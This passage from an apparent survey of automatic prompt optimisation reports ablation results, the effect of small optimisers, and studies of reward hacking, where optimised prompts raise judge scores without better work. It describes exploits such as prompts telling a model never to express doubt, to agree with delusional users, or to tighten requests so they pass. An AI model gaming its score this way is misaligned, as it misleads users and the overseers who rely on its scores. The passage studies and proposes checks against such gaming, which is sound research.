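OptiMAS starts with a single agent and can add others, and it can change the agents' tools and written skills as well as their prompts. Its gains therefore do not measure the effect of prompt optimisation alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent with Gemini 3 Flash as the optimiser. WorkBench tests office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and SWE-Bench tests repairs to real software.

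| Version | WorkBench, GPT-5 nano | WorkBench, Qwen3.6 35B | SWE-Bench, GPT-5 nano | SWE-Bench, Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 18.6 | 65.6 | 29.4 | 61.1 |
| Full OptiMAS | 64.0 | 84.5 | 41.7 | 68.9 |
| Without the ledger | 53.9 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 53.3 |
| Without extra practice on failed questions | 60.3 | 75.1 | 24.4 | 60.6 |

Removing the ledger lowered scores on WorkBench by 10 and 13 points, and with 618 test tasks, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. On SWE-Bench, both models scored below the starting agent without it. That result is less reliable because the test has only 60 problems and because, with GPT-5 nano, all four ablations that Cheng and colleagues ran scored below the starting agent.

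The ledger may matter so much partly because OptiMAS, like PROPEL, returns its latest version rather than its best. OptiMAS had only four validation problems for SWE-Bench, too few to identify the best version reliably.

MASPO's store of failed handovers had a much smaller effect. Removing it lowered the average from 70.4% to 69.7%. The whole drop came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the average on the other five benchmarks rose slightly. MASPO stores examples of failure, while OptiMAS stores what the optimiser tried and whether it worked. Neither *MAS-PromptBench* nor *CEPO* reports a test without past records.

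### Small agents and small optimisers

Agents of 4 to 9 billion parameters working in a team can benefit from better prompts, but in nearly all of these results a much larger model wrote the prompts. The exception is a test in which Wang and colleagues used Qwen3 8B as agent, optimiser and judge. The chain's average score rose from 65.3% to 67.7%, a little under half the gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

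More than three quarters of that smaller gain came from the two coding benchmarks. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B improved its own team by less than 1 point, while Gemini had improved it by 10. A model that can't answer a science question will have trouble judging which of two answers is better, so the weak point may be judging answers rather than writing prompts. The experiment replaced the model in both roles at once, so it can't separate their effects.

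Cheng and colleagues replaced only the optimiser, using Qwen3.6 35B instead of Gemini 3 Flash. With Qwen agents, the gain on WorkBench fell from 18.9 to 8.5 points. On two tests that require long web searches, the gain fell from 8.1 to 1.6 points (GAIA) and from 9.9 to 1.1 points (BrowseComp), leaving a gain of about one question on each. They attribute this to the length of the traces, since Qwen can read about a quarter as much text at once as Gemini. They also expect much weaker models to have trouble working as agents in OptiMAS, because the system relies on its agents to use tools and delegate work correctly.

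## Applied studies, and prompts that raise the score without improving the work

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far count correct answers. In applied work, some mistakes are more serious than others, and a judge model often assigns the score. Both differences make it easier for a prompt search to raise the score without making the results more useful.

### Checking citations

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested whether language models can tell sound academic references from fabricated or inaccurate ones. In the basic test, the model judges one reference at a time and can't look anything up. The researchers used GEPA to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then compared Haiku using that prompt with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 using the original one. The test had 831 references that the optimiser never saw.

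The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad, which is the 2% share that Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference.

| Model and prompt | Detection (%) | False alarms (%) | Bad references caught | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, original | 87.1 | 46.8 | 17 | 459 |
| Haiku, GEPA | 74.6 | 22.4 | 15 | 220 |
| Opus, original | 90.0 | 20.5 | 18 | 201 |

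GEPA halved Haiku's false alarms, but Haiku also caught fewer bad references. Opus caught far more of them at a similar false-alarm rate, and an optimised prompt might have widened the gap.

Part of Haiku's gain may come from flagging fewer references of every kind. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement with the measure

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that only becomes more cautious keeps the same d′. Haiku's d′ rose from 1.21 to 1.42, which is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance, while Opus had 2.11. A hand-written change had a similar effect on GPT-5.1 in a separate test with 150 references. A shorter prompt cut its false alarms from 58.0% to 21.2% and its detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%, and d′ rose from 1.16 to 1.38.

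Caution would help the smallest models even less. Qwen3 4B flagged 97.5% of the bad references and 94.0% of the good ones, and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions did no better. Nobody optimised the prompts for these models, but a prompt can't give a model knowledge of which papers exist.

GEPA's objective was the average of the detection rate and the share of good references left alone. This average rose by 10.0 points on the 200 validation references and by 5.9 points on the test set. Some of that gap is the usual effect of choosing the prompt with the highest validation score, as with OPRO's training scores.

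Kim and colleagues also warn that the optimiser can copy details of the dataset into the prompt. GEPA's optimiser reads feedback on individual mistakes, so it could add an instruction to reject a fabricated paper by its title. That would raise the score whenever the same entry came up again but wouldn't help with new references. PromptWizard's question about cheese, described earlier, was a leak of this kind.

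As a safeguard, they told the optimiser to describe mistakes only in general terms and not to copy author names, titles, citation keys or dataset statistics. They also published the final prompt so that others could inspect it. They report no run without the safeguard, so it is unclear how much copying it prevented.

### Optimised prompts and worked examples

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* compared prompt optimisation with simpler ways of using the same labelled examples. The optimisation method was modelled on PE2, with GPT-4o mini as both optimiser and target. It used half of the examples for validation and ran for at most three rounds. The simpler methods either put all the examples in the prompt or retrieved the five most similar to each question.

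The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on six datasets, with 200 test questions each. The datasets cover arithmetic, logic, reading, facts and social situations.

| Technique | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples in the prompt | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Five retrieved examples | 75.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Optimised instruction | 74.1 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

The plain prompt with no examples scored 74.5%, and the optimised prompts answered three to six fewer questions correctly out of 1,200. Optimisation didn't improve with more examples, and it beat every other technique only on the social questions, where its best score was 79.0%, three more correct answers than the plain prompt.

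The paper found no statistically significant differences, but it tested only the best setting for each dataset against the runner-up, and sometimes the two were versions of the same technique. With 300 examples, retrieval beat optimisation by 4.3 points on average, or about 2.5 standard errors assuming the scores are independent. Half of that lead came from arithmetic, where retrieval scored 66.0% and the optimised instruction scored 53.0%.

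The set-up may have limited the optimiser. The starting prompts asked for an answer without explanation, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format, so it may have been unable to add a request for step-by-step working, which is often the most useful change for arithmetic. Still, the result agrees with the query-routing study, in which chosen examples usually beat GEPA's rewritten prompts.

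Hand-written prompts can also do better than optimised ones. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, raising its score on algebra from 91.7% to 100%. But on the same questions, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did better with a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt than with GEPA's.

### Prompts that please the judge

When a judge model supplies the score, the search favours whatever that judge rates highly, including habits unrelated to quality. Keeping the top-scoring prompts is enough to exploit the judge's weakness, even if the optimiser has no information about it.

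The earlier arithmetic for noisy scores shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true quality of eight proposals has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias towards their style has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer will on average score 5.9 points above the mean but be only 0.3 points above it in true quality. More test questions would reduce noise, but not a bias that affects every answer.

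*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such failures in systems that optimised prompts for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives figures for one case. After a rewritten prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

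In another case, the optimiser was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the ruined prompt.

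Bad reference labels can do similar damage. After one label became corrupted, an optimiser deleted correct compliance rules from the prompt to match it. The corruption was accidental, but someone could also tamper with feedback deliberately to steer an optimiser towards harmful prompts.

These are one engineer's reports about private systems, with 9 to 100 cases per test set and mostly single runs. They show that such failures happen, but not how often.

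*PrefPO* tries to measure how often a related problem, which it calls prompt hacking, occurs. The test used 148 writing requests with conditions that a program can check. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts, and GPT-5 rewrote the requests to make GPT-4o pass. One rewrite changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and others banned words that the original request allowed. Such changes make the answers pass more reliably, but restrict them more than the user asked.

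In PrefPO, a judge compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, and the optimiser then rewrites the prompt whose output lost. A "minimal" version adds an instruction to change as little as possible. GPT-4.1 checked each final prompt for hacking three times, and the majority verdict counted.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking (%) | Passed all 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8 | – |
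| TextGrad | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| PrefPO | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| PrefPO, minimal | about 31 | 75.7 |

No optimiser had changed the original requests, so the flags on them must be false alarms, and no person checked the other flags. The true rates of hacking are therefore uncertain, but the gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is much too large to be due to chance. Asking for minimal changes reduced hacking only slightly and lowered the pass rate by almost 7 points.

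The same experiments offer some evidence of how much the choice of optimiser and judge matters. Compared with using GPT-4o in both roles, switching the optimiser to GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, and switching the judge to GPT-5 improved it by 6.1%.

### Whether a reader can spot the exploit

An optimised prompt is ordinary text, so a person might notice an instruction that exploits a flawed score. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with three tasks whose scores they had deliberately made exploitable:

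- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it.
- **Delusional beliefs.** The score rewarded agreement with users who trusted AI uncritically, and sensible answers to everyone else.
- **Word chains.** The target had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism too, so an answer that admitted no faults scored higher.

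GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used GEPA to write the prompts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-5 then checked each prompt for an instruction to use the exploit.

The prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually described the exploit explicitly. One word-chain prompt instructed the target model never to "express doubt about your own answer". It scored 0.63 out of 1 on the flawed metric and 0.24 on a metric that also rewarded honest criticism.

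For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning and had GPT-5 read its reasoning. Among word-chain models that often exploited the score, the reasoning revealed the exploit in 1% of cases, compared with 93% for GEPA's prompts.

That 93% comes from runs in which the optimiser was instructed to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GEPA found the word-chain exploit often in only one run, and its prompts stated the exploit in 32% of cases. On the hinted questions, the instruction barely changed how openly the prompts stated the exploit.

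Another reason not to rely on readability is that GPT-5 knew which exploit to look for, which a person reviewing a new prompt usually wouldn't. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that need no step-by-step reasoning, where they expected reading the prompt to reveal the most compared with reading the model's reasoning.

A few prompts encouraged exploitation indirectly. One told the target to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Others demanded a chain of exactly three words with no weak links, and the target often reached three words by including a weak link without flagging it. In an earlier version of that task, the target rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimiser did not have to write the exploit into the prompt.

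A clear instruction to exploit the score can also fail because the target model doesn't follow it. One kind of hint rewarded repeating an earlier answer, but the question included an instruction not to rely on that answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed this conflict for one optimised prompt, the average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Checks before using an optimised prompt

Held-out data should include enough cases to measure each kind of mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used GEPA on judges that look for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. One winning prompt wrongly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes during development and 49 of 224 new ones. A prompt that wrongly flags 22% of complete notes would do that well on a sample of 22 about one time in nine, so a search that tries many prompts could easily find a lucky one. In two other searches, false alarms did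 not change. Of 131 omissions, one winning prompt caught 22, up from 21, and the other caught 11, down from 17.

**A second grader** helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. In *HALLMARK*, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both wrong on 274 of 1,119 references, about twice as many as would be expected if their errors were unrelated. A mechanical rule may be a better second check than another model. In Wahi's current system, such rules can reject a prompt that the judge has approved. Its test sets also contain planted cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

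A different measurement can also reveal side effects that the main score misses. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3 8B's rating at noughts and crosses, but the number of distinct games among 200 played against one opponent fell from 96 to 6.

Removing instructions that don't affect the score makes the final prompt easier to read. Biddulph and Carroll had a model propose cuts and tested each shortened version. They could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the exploits remained just as visible.

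They also had a model delete the exploit from the word-chain prompts. When they told it what to look for, the share of answers without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%. When they gave it only a general definition of cheating, the share fell to 43%. In that case the model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user had asked for criticism.
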